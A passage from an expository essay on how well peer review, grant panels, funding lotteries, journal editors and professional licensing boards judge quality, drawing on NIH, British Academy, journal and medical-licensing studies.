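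Reviewers' verdicts are therefore most trustworthy when the differences between submissions are large. A paper that several reviewers score far below the rest is probably weaker, and a funder has good reason to prefer applications near the top of the list to those near the middle. Small differences between strong papers or proposals deserve much less weight, and acceptance is poor evidence that a paper contains no serious errors. Rejection can be badly wrong too. The most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of those it accepted.

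## Grant panels and funding by partial lottery

A grant panel's hardest decisions are about good proposals, because there usually isn't enough money to fund them all. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, the NIH and similar agencies typically stop funding somewhere between the top 10% and the top 20% of applications. Small differences in score matter most to applicants near the cutoff.

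### How a study section reaches a score

The NIH calls its grant panels study sections. *Your comments are meaner than your score*, by Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, describes how these panels work. Before the meeting, an official assigns each application to three members. Each member writes a critique, scores the application on five criteria, such as significance and innovation, and gives it an overall score from 1 (the best) to 9. The official averages the three overall scores, and the panel discusses only the better-scoring half of the applications. The rest cannot be funded in that round.

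At the meeting, the three reviewers announce their scores and summarise their critiques, and then everyone joins the discussion. The reviewers then announce their final scores, and the other members vote privately. Those members are expected to stay within the reviewers' range, or to tell the panel if they don't. The panel's score is the average of all the votes, multiplied by ten and rounded. Suppose the reviewers finish at 2, 3 and 3, and of nine other members, five vote 3 and four vote 2. The average is 31/12, or about 2.58, so the application scores 26. Three quarters of those votes came from members who had not been asked to review it. NIH officials use these scores to decide what to fund.

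### Forty-three reviewers and no agreement

NIH review meetings are confidential, so a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison staged its own. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) analysed the scores and written critiques that 43 reviewers gave to 25 real applications. The NIH had funded some at the first attempt and the others only after revision.

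Neither the reviewers' scores nor their critiques showed any agreement about which applications were better. The reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. Elizabeth Pier told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was very consistent in their own scoring. One reviewer might give a 2 to every application with four weaknesses, while another gave a 4. Pier and colleagues concluded that an application's fate seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the proposed research.

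A larger experiment found slightly more agreement. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 proposals for R01 grants, the NIH's main type of research grant, with about 26 reading each proposal. They estimated that the average score of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take twelve reviewers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the three-reviewer figure implies a correlation of about 0.08 between two individual reviewers' scores.

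The reviewers agreed most about the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suspect that the reviewers were counting earlier grants and publications, which is easy to do consistently but doesn't necessarily identify the best proposal.

### Were the proposals too similar?

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee replied that every application in the 2018 study was good enough to win funding eventually, and that this range restriction can produce such a result even if reviewers are good at separating strong proposals from weak ones. They analysed real scores for 2,076 NIH applications of all levels of quality. The correlation between single reviewers' scores was 0.34, the same as the average for journals, which implies a reliability of 0.61 for the average score of three reviewers. When they kept only the applications with the best average scores, estimated agreement fell to zero and stayed there until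 they included about the top 70%.

Their general point is right, but this demonstration exaggerates it. They selected the top applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. An application that happened to get one harsh reviewer tended to drop out, so the remaining averages looked more alike than the applications were. In the 2018 study, by contrast, new reviewers scored applications that the NIH had already selected. Suppose that an earlier panel picks the best 18% of applications, that its scores have a reliability of 0.61, and that quality follows a bell curve. New reviewers' scores should then correlate at about 0.21. The confidence interval around the 2018 study's estimate of zero reaches only 0.14, and the larger experiment implies 0.08.

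Range restriction therefore probably explains much but not all of the low agreement. Another possible reason is that both experiments replaced the applicants' names with invented ones. Real NIH reviewers see the names, and if they all favour well-known scientists, they will agree more.

Data from Norway also suggest that grant reviewers do better when the proposals vary more. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews at four funders and found average ICCs of 0.50 to 0.65. Reviewers' stable tendencies to agree or disagree with their colleagues accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, while the application accounted for 24.1% and over half remained unexplained. The researchers concluded that changing reviewers' behaviour alone is unlikely to help much, and that clearer criteria and more structured review forms would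 help modestly.

### What discussion does to the scores

A panel meeting should in principle correct some individual errors, since a member who has missed a flaw can hear of it from a colleague. Pier and colleagues tested this in an earlier study with 42 experienced reviewers in four panels of 8 to 12. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 applications and followed NIH procedure, and most reviewers said the meetings were very similar or identical to real ones. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa but allows more than two judges.

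| | Three reviewers' first scores | Their final scores | Whole panel's final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a panel | 0.090 | 0.553 | 0.665 |
| Agreement between panels | 0.231 | 0.095 | −0.052 |

Discussion made members of the same panel agree much more with each other, but different panels agreed less. The assigned reviewers in two panels gave one application, which the researchers called Molloy, the same average score of 3.0. In one panel, the three reviewers had settled on 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems. All three immediately changed to 5, and the application finished with 50. The other panel gave it 30, and a third dropped it without discussion.

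Discussion can have this effect by undoing the benefit of averaging. With the NIH figures above, two panels' average scores correlate at 0.61 if the three reviewers on each panel score independently. If the most persuasive reviewer on each panel wins over the other two, each panel is unanimous, but its score is one person's opinion, and the correlation falls to 0.34. If the reviewers instead compromise on their average, each panel is just as unanimous, but the correlation stays at 0.61.

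The loss of agreement between panels is less certain than the gain within them. Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, and the average gap between their highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the growth may also come from how applications were selected for discussion. A panel discussed an application only if its reviewers had first scored it well, so the early scores for these 12 were bound to be fairly close, while their final scores could diverge.

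Discussion has not been shown to make panels' scores more reliable. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications, and discussion did not improve reliability there either. Agreement isn't always low, though. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* reports high agreement among reviewers of European fellowship and training proposals, both before and after they met.

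### The case for drawing lots

In a partial lottery, experts screen the proposals and a random draw decides among those that pass or tie. Supporters argue that scores near the funding line carry little information. The reliability for three NIH reviewers is 0.61. On the generous assumption that all their agreement reflects the quality of the proposals, and if scores follow a bell curve, a proposal ranked at the 10th percentile is better than one at the 20th about 65% of the time. For proposals at the 14th and 16th percentiles, the figure is 53%. Researchers dispute whether scores in this range predict later output, but even the optimistic estimates of their predictive power are low.

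Advocates of partial lotteries argue that ranking similar proposals more finely takes many more reviewers and lets in bias. A panel without the extra reviewers must still break near-ties, and may unintentionally favour a famous applicant or a safe topic. A draw takes seconds and isn't open to bias or lobbying, so advocates conclude that funders should use one when proposals are too close to call.

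A 53% chance of choosing the better proposal is still better than a coin toss, and using the scores takes no extra work once reviewers have produced them, so the scores' low accuracy alone doesn't justify drawing lots. A lottery makes sense only if it lets the funder ask less of its reviewers, or if the harm from bias in close decisions outweighs the benefit of using the scores. At ICLR, the bias in decisions on borderline papers was fairly small. If grant panels are similar, saving reviewers' time is probably the stronger argument for a lottery.

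### How much to leave to chance

Funders differ greatly in how much they leave to chance. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, asks its Fellows only whether each application for a small research grant is good enough, then draws the winners at random from all that pass. *Sceptics and champions*, by Davies and Ingram, describes a more cautious design that the University of Leeds and the medical charity Wellcome have used. The best proposals are funded outright, the worst are rejected, and the draw covers only a middle band. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a draw only to break ties, according to SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age*.

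A funder can estimate how much a proposal's score might have changed with different reviewers, and count proposals as tied if their scores differ by less than that margin. Requiring stronger evidence that one proposal is better than another makes the draw much larger. With three reviewers per proposal and a reliability of 0.61, a proposal at the 20th percentile would be statistically indistinguishable, at the usual 95% standard, from about four fifths of the others.

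The table compares the designs for a funder that has 100 proposals and can fund 20, again assuming that reliability is 0.61 and that reviewers' shared judgment reflects quality. The last column shows how many standard deviations the average quality of the funded proposals is above the average for all 100.

| Rule | Funded outright | In the draw | Quality of funded proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the 20 best scores | 20 | 0 | 1.09 |
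| Draw only among close ties | 18 | 4 | 1.09 |
| Draw in a middle band | 10 | 20 | 1.02 |
| Draw among all above a threshold | 0 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Draw among everybody | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Drawing lots among a few close proposals barely lowers the quality of what is funded, and drawing lots across a fairly wide middle band lowers it only a little. Drawing lots among everyone who passes a threshold loses more than half of the benefit of review when most applicants pass. If half of what reviewers' judgments have in common is prejudice, every figure falls by about 30%, but the comparison between the rules stays the same. The British Academy's design is easier to defend for its own grants, worth at most £10,000, than for a grant that pays for a laboratory.

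### The British Academy's results

The British Academy started its lottery in 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70%, from roughly 600 to over 1,100 in the latest round. About 60% passed the threshold in each round. In the 2025-26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. If 60% passed again, an application that reached the draw had about a one in three chance of an award.

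The mix of applicants and winners changed too. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applications and from 11% to 17% of awards. Black and Black British researchers rose from 3% to 4% of applications and from 2% to 3% of awards. The share of awards going to independent researchers and people at universities outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose from 85% to 87%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

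Judging by the Academy's own figures, the mix of award winners probably changed mainly because the mix of applicants did, though the Academy presents the lottery as less open to unconscious bias. Asian and Asian British researchers' share of awards was two points below their share of applications both before and after the lottery was introduced. If the Academy had kept its old way of choosing winners, and these researchers' relative success had stayed the same, their share of awards from the new applicants would have been about 16%, compared with the actual 17%. A fair draw can create a gap between groups only by luck, so any systematic gap that remains must arise when people decide which applications meet the threshold for the draw.

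A before-and-after comparison also can't show that the lottery caused the rise in applications. University budgets may have tightened, making small grants more attractive, or the publicity may have reached people who had never heard of the scheme. The ethnic mix of British academics may have been changing anyway. Even if the new system was responsible, people may have applied because the process was simpler rather than because they liked the lottery.

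Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, dealt with some of these problems by comparing the small grants with two of the Academy's fellowship schemes. If all three schemes would otherwise have followed the same trend, the extra growth in small-grant applicants is the effect of the lottery. They estimated that the lottery brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. The fellowships are a plausible but imperfect comparison because they serve researchers at particular career stages, whose numbers may change for unrelated reasons. Emond also works for the Academy.

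Nobody yet knows how the lottery has affected the research. The British Academy's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2025-2026* (2026) gives an average of 2.5 publications per award but no figure for the old system or for applicants who lost the draw. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028 to study outcomes. Because chance decides which of the applicants who pass get a grant, comparing winners and losers should give a good estimate of how a grant affects a researcher's career. That comparison can't show whether a panel would have chosen better projects. To test that, the Academy could ask assessors to rank the proposals that pass, keep the ranking sealed until after the draw, and later check whether the higher-ranked winners did better.

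### Fairness, trust and effort

Some applicants think it unfair that a better proposal can lose to a worse one. Leeds ran a lottery for projects to improve research culture, in which reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each proposal. Of 26 new proposals, six passed on every question and won outright. Another six failed on exactly one question and entered a draw for the one remaining grant. Twelve applicants later answered a questionnaire from Davies and Ingram about the process. Seven said the lottery had not affected their decision to apply, while three said it had put them off, including one who was annoyed that a lower-scoring proposal could beat theirs.

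This is weak evidence about how many people a lottery deters, because the questionnaire went only to people who had applied. The rise in applications at the British Academy suggests that deterrence is not the main effect there. The complaint also applies to ordinary panels, since a better proposal can lose when it draws harsher reviewers. But a panel at least tries to choose the better proposal, and an applicant may reasonably prefer losing through a panel's honest mistake to losing in a random draw.

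Leeds also reserved the right to repeat the draw if the result seemed to favour a privileged group. It didn't need to repeat it, but the rule weakens the case that the draw was fair, because organisers who can reject a result they dislike have partly replaced chance with their own judgement.

Public trust is harder to assess, because the available evidence mostly concerns researchers and funders. According to the British Academy's chief executive, cited in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), rejected applicants accept the outcome more readily. The Academy has an interest in the success of its own trial, but the claim is plausible, since losing a draw after passing the threshold does not reflect badly on the proposal. Six research funders, in interviews cited by Davies and Ingram, named fairness as their main reason for trying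 lotteries, but they found lotteries difficult to explain and worried about their reputations. Taxpayers may be less accepting than applicants, especially if they hear about the draw but not the threshold.

A lottery may also change how much effort applicants put into their proposals. Once a proposal is good enough to pass the threshold, improving it further doesn't raise its chance of funding. This saves applicants time but may lead some to submit hurried proposals. The British Academy's pass rate has stayed at around 60%, which suggests that the quality of proposals hasn't collapsed, although assessors could have become more lenient without noticing.

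Reviewers spend less time on each proposal but may have more to read. If applications rise by 70%, the time spent on each must fall by more than 40% to reduce the total. At Leeds, which received about as many applications as in the previous year, the process did get lighter. It used 14 reviewers instead of 20, and they completed every review, whereas 15 reviews were missing the year before. However, Leeds had also replaced a ten-criterion scoring system with the six yes-or-no questions, which it could have done without a lottery.

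The draw also changes what a grant certifies. Winning a grant through the British Academy's scheme shows only that the proposal passed the threshold, as did those of about 60% of applicants. Davies and Ingram ask whether universities can still fairly judge departments by their grant income once funders openly use chance. Luck also affected grant income before lotteries, but a hiring committee could more easily mistake it for merit.

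## Editorial discretion and correction after publication

A grant panel aggregates its members' opinions by a fixed rule, averaging their votes into a score, so no single member decides which proposals get money. At most journals, reviewers only advise the editor, who has discretion, the authority to decide each case on its merits. The editor can accept a paper the reviewers disliked or reject one they all praised, usually signs the decision letter, and is personally responsible for the result.

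### Rejection without review

The editor first decides whether to send a manuscript to reviewers or reject it without review, which is called desk rejection. According to *A look inside the black box*, one or two editors at each of three leading biomedical journals desk-rejected 50–80% of submissions. They did so because the topic was not new or did not suit the readers, the methods were weak, or the results would not change clinical practice.

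Editors of the same journal can apply such criteria quite differently. In *Desk Rejection Decisions* (Künzli, von dem Knesebeck and colleagues, 2026), the three co-editors-in-chief of a public health journal independently screened the same 30 manuscripts. They rejected 47%, 80% and 60%, and all three made the same decision on 43% of the manuscripts. With those rejection rates, they would have agreed on 27% by chance. They could not have agreed on more than 67%, because the strictest editor rejected ten more manuscripts than the most lenient. They disagreed mainly about "novelty" and "originality", which the journal had never defined.

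In a larger test at the journal *Biological Conservation*, ten editors each judged 40 old manuscripts, half of which the journal had originally desk-rejected. *Are scientific editors reliable gatekeepers of the publication process* reports that at least seven of the ten editors agreed on 29 of the manuscripts. If each editor had decided by coin toss, that would have happened for about 14. The editors sometimes judged papers outside their own fields, so they may be more consistent in their normal work.

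Desk rejections seem to pick out weaker papers on average. In *What do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2017) studied about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Papers that editors sent to reviewers and then rejected had roughly 80% more citations than papers they rejected without review. None of these papers appeared in the journal that rejected them, so publication there can't explain the gap. Reviewers' comments may have helped some authors improve their papers, but probably not enough to produce so large a difference.

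### The most cited rejected papers

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals published 62, and other journals eventually published 757. On average, manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

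Chance could easily have produced this apparent failure, because the journals accepted so few papers. If they had picked 62 papers at random from the 819 that were eventually published, they would have accepted about one of the top 14 on average, and none about a third of the time. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014) gives the number of desk rejections as 722, or 72% of submissions. At that rate, editors who ignored merit would have desk-rejected about ten of the top 14.

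The result therefore suggests that the editors were no better than chance at spotting the few papers that would become famous, although 14 papers are too few to be sure. It doesn't show that editors are hostile to outstanding work. Siler and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the rejected manuscripts may have suited specialist journals better.

Evidence from ecology seems more favourable to editors. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, asked researchers where they had first sent 10,580 papers that were later published. Only 3.8% of rejected papers were later cited more than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. This comparison is biased in the editors' favour, though, because 78% of rejected manuscripts went to journals with a lower impact factor (a measure of how often a journal's papers are cited), where they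 probably had fewer readers. Of the rejected papers, 9.2% were among the most cited tenth in the journals that finally published them, close to the 10% expected by chance.

What happens to papers after rejection offers a partial check on a journal's decisions. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports that 57% of the papers rejected by a journal of social simulation later appeared in journals with a higher impact factor, but only 38% of those were cited more than the rejecting journal's average article of the same year. A few highly cited articles probably raise that average, so many of the journal's own articles would fall short of it too.

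### Choosing reviewers and weighing their reports

The editor chooses reviewers for the manuscripts that pass the first screening, and this choice can influence the verdict. Kravitz, Franks and colleagues (2010), in *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, analysed 5,881 reviews of 2,264 manuscripts at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. Recommendations by the same reviewer on different manuscripts were more alike (an intraclass correlation of 0.23) than recommendations by different reviewers on the same manuscript (0.17). An editor who knows which reviewers are harsh could get a paper rejected by sending it to them, without openly overruling anyone.

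Editors have less control over who reviews a paper than they used to, because so many scientists decline to review. Künzli and colleagues' journal has to ask 20 to 40 people to get two reviews.

Reviewers at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* agreed about rejection only slightly more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.11. Editors nevertheless gave their recommendations considerable weight:

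| Reviewers' recommendations | Manuscripts | Rejected by the editor |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recommended rejection | 1,080 | 20% |
| Reviewers disagreed about rejection | 1,027 | 71% |
| Everybody recommended rejection | 157 | 88% |

When reviewers disagreed, editors usually sided with those who wanted to reject. Editors rejected about 219 papers that no reviewer had wanted to reject, and did not reject about 18 that every reviewer had wanted to reject. The first figure overstates how often editors overruled their reviewers, because a reviewer who asked for major revisions may have thought the paper was weak.

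Kravitz and colleagues suggest that journals could ask reviewers only for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, without a recommendation. Card and DellaVigna's economics data give some reason to keep recommendations. Papers whose reviewers all recommended revision received many times more citations than those whose reviewers all chose "definitely reject". Editors followed the recommendations closely. When a paper had two reviewers, editors almost never invited a revision after two negative reports, but did so 25% of the time after two weak recommendations to revise and at least 80% of the time after two firm ones.

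The editors also had information that the reviewers' recommendations did not capture. Card and DellaVigna estimate that its correlation with later citations was about 0.2. The information may have come from the editor's own reading of the paper or from the reviewers' written comments. The estimate could be too high, because publication itself attracts citations.

### Reviewers' advice and authors' records

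Economics editors favoured authors with stronger publication records, but gave those records only about a fifth of the weight that would have maximised citations. Among papers with similar reviews, those by authors with eight recent publications received two to three times as many citations as those by authors with none, so an editor who cared only about citations would have favoured established authors well beyond what the reviewers recommended.

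Card and DellaVigna tested whether citations exaggerate the quality of well-known authors' papers or reviewers and editors hold those authors to a higher standard. They showed economists pairs of published papers, one by a prolific author and one by an author with few recent publications. They gave the actual citation counts and asked how many citations each paper deserved relative to the other. On average, the respondents would have lowered the prolific authors' relative citations by only 2%, which was indistinguishable from zero. Card and DellaVigna conclude that reviewers and editors hold established authors to a higher standard.

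The survey is not decisive, because respondents who see the actual citation counts may give answers close to them. Its conclusion is also in some tension with the experiments in which a famous name raised reviewers' ratings. Both findings could be right if fame increases citations even more than it increases ratings.

### Correction after publication

Acceptance is provisional, since readers can find errors that the reviewers missed. The journal can then publish a correction or, in serious cases, retract the paper, announcing that nobody should rely on it any longer. A critic can also publish a comment that sets out an objection for readers to judge. A replication can go further, because it produces evidence that the editor and reviewers never had.

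Mistaken rejections are easier to correct than mistaken acceptances. A researcher whose paper is rejected has a strong reason to send it to another journal, although Paine and Fox found that each rejection delayed publication by an average of 234 days. A flawed paper that a journal has accepted is re-examined only if someone else takes the time, and that person may get little credit for it.

Correction can take months or many years. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list contested papers in machine learning. One, on training models with privacy guarantees, won an award at ICML in 2022, and critics challenged both its statistics and its proofs the same year. Another, a 2020 paper from OpenAI, included a formula meant to give the exact change in a language model's output when people keep only the best of several attempts. Other researchers built on the formula for about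 four years before anyone showed that it gave only an upper limit. Schaeffer and colleagues chose these cases to support an argument, so the cases don't show how long correction usually takes. Systematic checks can take even longer. The papers that Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate were eight to seventeen years old by the time the results came out.

### A conference track for refutations

Machine learning conferences are particularly bad at correcting errors. Journals can retract a paper or attach a correction, but according to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest conferences have no editorial board with the power to do either. A flawed paper's authors decide whether to withdraw it, and they seldom do. Critics can write blog posts or comment on social media, but these carry less authority than a peer-reviewed paper, and a large following may matter more than a good argument. Even a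 published critique may reach few readers. One in the online journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track with the same prestige as ordinary papers. Independent reviewers would assess each critique, and the criticised paper's authors could take part in the review. The track would cover more than failed replications, because a result can be reproducible and still misleading. For example, several papers predicted that generative models would rapidly deteriorate as they trained on the output of earlier models. That conclusion depended on assuming that each new model would train only on its predecessor's output. Critics found little or no deterioration when they mixed in real data.

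The proposal reasonably answers the objection that refutations would face the same unreliable reviewers as other submissions. A critic can spend months on a single paper, whereas conference reviewers have a few weeks for all of theirs. Reviewers of a critique also often have a narrower question to answer, such as whether one step of a proof is wrong.

But the track would not retract anything. Readers who found the original paper could still miss the refutation unless the conference linked the two. Critics might also attack famous papers to advance their own careers, and reviewers would then have to decide which errors mattered. Schaeffer and colleagues have a personal interest, since some of them wrote critiques they cite as examples. They acknowledge that each of their anecdotes about such disputes probably has two sides, and suggest a pilot to test whether the track works.

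### One editor or a vote

In simulations, journals appear to select better papers when editors use more discretion. Esarey (2017), in *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?*, modelled a journal that accepts about 10% of submissions and whose readers' opinions correlate at 0.5. When three reviewers decided by majority vote, the average reader ranked 11.7% of the published papers below the 65th percentile. That share fell to 5.6% when the editor ignored the votes and averaged the reviewers' detailed opinions with his own, and to 1.4% when he also desk-rejected every paper he considered worse than the median.

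The simulated editor, however, follows a fixed rule rather than using real discretion. It does better partly because it has four opinions instead of three and exact scores instead of yes-or-no votes. A committee that averaged the same scores would do equally well. The simulation does support collecting detailed assessments and screening out weak papers early.

A single editor could be more consistent than a changing group of reviewers, but most journals have several editors. The public health editors differed greatly in how often they rejected papers without sending them for review. At the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, by contrast, which of the 57 deputy editors handled a reviewed paper explained only about 2% of the variation in decisions. The deputies were therefore similarly strict overall, but they could still have had different tastes. For example, a deputy who preferred clinical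 trials and one who preferred studies of medical education might have rejected equal shares of their papers.

An editor's taste does the most harm when it also guides the choice of reviewers. In another of Esarey's simulations, readers are split evenly between two subfields, and their opinions correlate at 0.9 within a subfield and 0.1 between subfields. Two reviewers come from one subfield, and the third reviewer and the editor come from the other. The average published paper then ranks at the 85th percentile. By a rough calculation on the same assumptions, if the editor chose every reviewer from his own subfield, the average published paper would rank at about the 93rd percentile for readers in that subfield and about the 55th for readers in the other.

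Favouritism is harder to prove. Card and DellaVigna cite several studies finding that economics journals were more likely to accept papers by authors with professional ties to the editor. Those papers also received more citations, so editors may have been using what they knew about the work instead of helping friends. Voting does not always prevent favouritism, since Card and DellaVigna also cite strong evidence of it in elections to China's academies of science and engineering.

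The best argument for having one editor decide is that somebody must answer for the decision. Nikolić (2026), in *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, objects that editors answer for very little in practice. He argues that a judgement is checkable only if someone records its basis, measures its reliability and allows others to challenge it. Desk rejection usually meets none of these conditions, even though editors have the most freedom at that stage. Codes of ethics forbid corruption and require editors to manage conflicts of interest, but they do not require a specific reason for each rejection. Nikolić proposes that journals measure how consistently their editors screen submissions and give authors reasons specific enough to dispute.

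Nikolić presents a conceptual argument and has not tested whether his reforms would improve decisions. Written reasons would take time, and an editor can write a plausible reason for a decision made on instinct. Measuring consistency is more promising and can take little effort. Künzli and colleagues needed only 30 manuscripts to find out how much they disagreed, and their journal now plans to get a second opinion before sending a paper to reviewers.

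## Licensing: certifying the person instead of the work

A licensing board judges the person who will do the work, before most of it exists, whereas reviewers, grant panels and editors judge one piece of work at a time. A licence is legal permission to practise an occupation, and practising without one is illegal. Voluntary certification gives the public similar information but leaves uncertified people free to work. An American doctor needs a state licence to treat patients but can work without a certificate from the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which examines specialists in adult medicine. Inspectors judge the work regardless of who did it, as when a building inspector checks the wiring in a house.

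Licensing makes sense when there is too much work to inspect, or when an inspector could not judge it. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 200 days a year, gets through 100,000 consultations in 25 years. Having a second doctor check each one would roughly double the cost, and the notes would often not show what the first doctor had missed. A licensing board can instead test the doctor once and revoke his license if he turns out to be dangerous. The threat of losing his license also gives him a reason to be careful with work that nobody will check. Licensing relies on people staying much the same after they pass the test, which is reasonable to expect of most doctors but not of an AI system that its developer can replace overnight.

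### The parts of a licence

Candidates for a medical licence complete their training and then pass examinations. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) describes the examinations Canadian doctors took in the 1990s. The written examination, usually taken at the end of medical school, had about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 clinical problems, which focused on decisions where a mistake could harm the patient. After at least a year of supervised practice, candidates took a clinical examination with 20 cases. They questioned and examined people trained to play patients, while physicians watched and filled in a checklist.

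Supervised practice lets senior doctors observe a trainee for years instead of a day. Many boards also require doctors to renew their licences, often through further study, because medicine changes and people forget.

After licensing a doctor, boards learn about most problems from complaints. In Canada and the United States, the authorities investigate every written complaint, try to settle minor ones informally and send the rest to a committee. Most complaints end in education, a caution or a warning. The most serious ones, and all involving sexual misconduct, go to a formal hearing, where the doctor can lose his licence.

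### Do examination scores predict later performance?

Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors who took the clinical examination between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005 the authorities had received 1,116 complaints about them and upheld 696. Doctors who had communicated badly with the examination's simulated patients had more upheld complaints.

| Communication score | Doctors | Upheld complaints | Per 100 years of practice |
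|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 853 | 236 | 4.26 |
| Second quarter | 847 | 159 | 2.92 |
| Third quarter | 867 | 152 | 2.68 |
| Highest quarter | 857 | 149 | 2.51 |

Doctors in the lowest quarter for communication had 52% more upheld complaints than those in the highest, after adjusting for sex, specialty, province and country of training. A score two standard deviations lower was associated with 38% more upheld complaints. Examiners had marked communication in only three or four cases, so the score's reliability was about 0.41. A rough correction for this suggests that the 38% would have been about 65% if examiners had measured communication perfectly.

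Scores for taking a history, examining the patient and reaching a diagnosis in the clinical examination did not predict complaints. In the written examination, scores on the problems about critical decisions predicted complaints about quality of care, but the link with the multiple-choice score was weaker and not statistically significant.

A score that predicts complaints isn't necessarily a good reason to refuse someone a licence. If the authorities had excluded the lowest-scoring quarter, they would have lost 853 doctors, at least 617 of whom had no upheld complaint during the study. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of quality, because patients often can't tell a poor decision from bad luck and may excuse many faults in a pleasant doctor.

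Patient deaths are a measure of doctors' performance that depends less on opinion. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, compared new doctors' examination scores with their hospital patients' outcomes. According to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), the study covered nearly 7,000 doctors and half a million hospital stays, and higher scores were associated with fewer deaths and readmissions. Supervisors' ratings from the end of training were not. ABIM runs the examination, so it has an interest in the result, but other researchers have found similar patterns. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links poor results in British postgraduate examinations to later sanctions. It also describes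 a 2014 study by John Norcini and colleagues, in which foreign-trained doctors with lower scores on the American licensing examination had higher death rates among their patients a decade later.

Researchers can't assign examination scores at random, and high scorers may get jobs at better hospitals, whose patients would do well anyway. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* attributes 12% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying to the hospital and 5% to the physician. By these figures, even a perfect test of physicians could account for at most about 5% of the variation. Such a test would help little in predicting one patient's outcome, but a small difference in skill matters more over the thousands of patients a doctor treats.

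Supervisors' ratings may be better at predicting how doctors behave. In *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023) studied 9,340 doctors and found that those rated below target for professionalism and communication were more likely to receive complaints in their first year after training. A supervisor can see a trainee being rude to patients, but few trainees have enough patients die for a supervisor to notice an unusual death rate.

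Knowing only whether a doctor is certified has been less informative. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes a study of 101,251 heart-attack patients in which board-certified doctors more often met standards of care, such as giving aspirin, but their patients did not have a lower death rate. Two other studies found fewer heart-attack deaths among certified doctors' patients. A certificate also discards most of the information in a score, because someone who barely passed gets the same certificate as the best candidate.

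### Early midwifery laws

Studies of examination scores mostly compare licensed practitioners with each other, so they can't show what would happen if nobody needed a licence. American midwifery offers a better test. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers the years from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states began to require licences for midwives, who had been wholly unregulated. At the start of this period, most women gave birth at home, and a single doctor or midwife was responsible for the outcome.

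Anderson and colleagues compared changes in maternal deaths in states that adopted a licensing law with changes in states that had not. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%, or about 47 deaths per 100,000 births at the average rate of the time. When the analysis allowed each state its own trend, the margin of error ran from roughly 3% to 12%. Deaths had not begun to fall in the year before a law took effect. The laws were also not clearly related to deaths from tetanus or from blood infections unconnected with childbirth, which would probably have fallen too if a general improvement in hygiene had been the cause.

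Deaths fell more where midwives had to graduate from a recognised school, and more in cities, where officials enforced the laws more strictly, which supports a real effect. But the laws could directly help only women who used midwives. If midwives attended 40% of births, as they did before the First World War, a 7% fall overall implies a fall of about 18% among their patients. If they attended 13%, as they did by 1935, the same overall fall implies a fall of more than half. Trained midwives in Sweden may have achieved a reduction nearly that large, but some American states required only basic instruction from a nurse or health officer. Most of the benefit therefore probably came early, when midwives attended more births, unless other improvements explain part of the overall fall.

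### Teachers and home repairs

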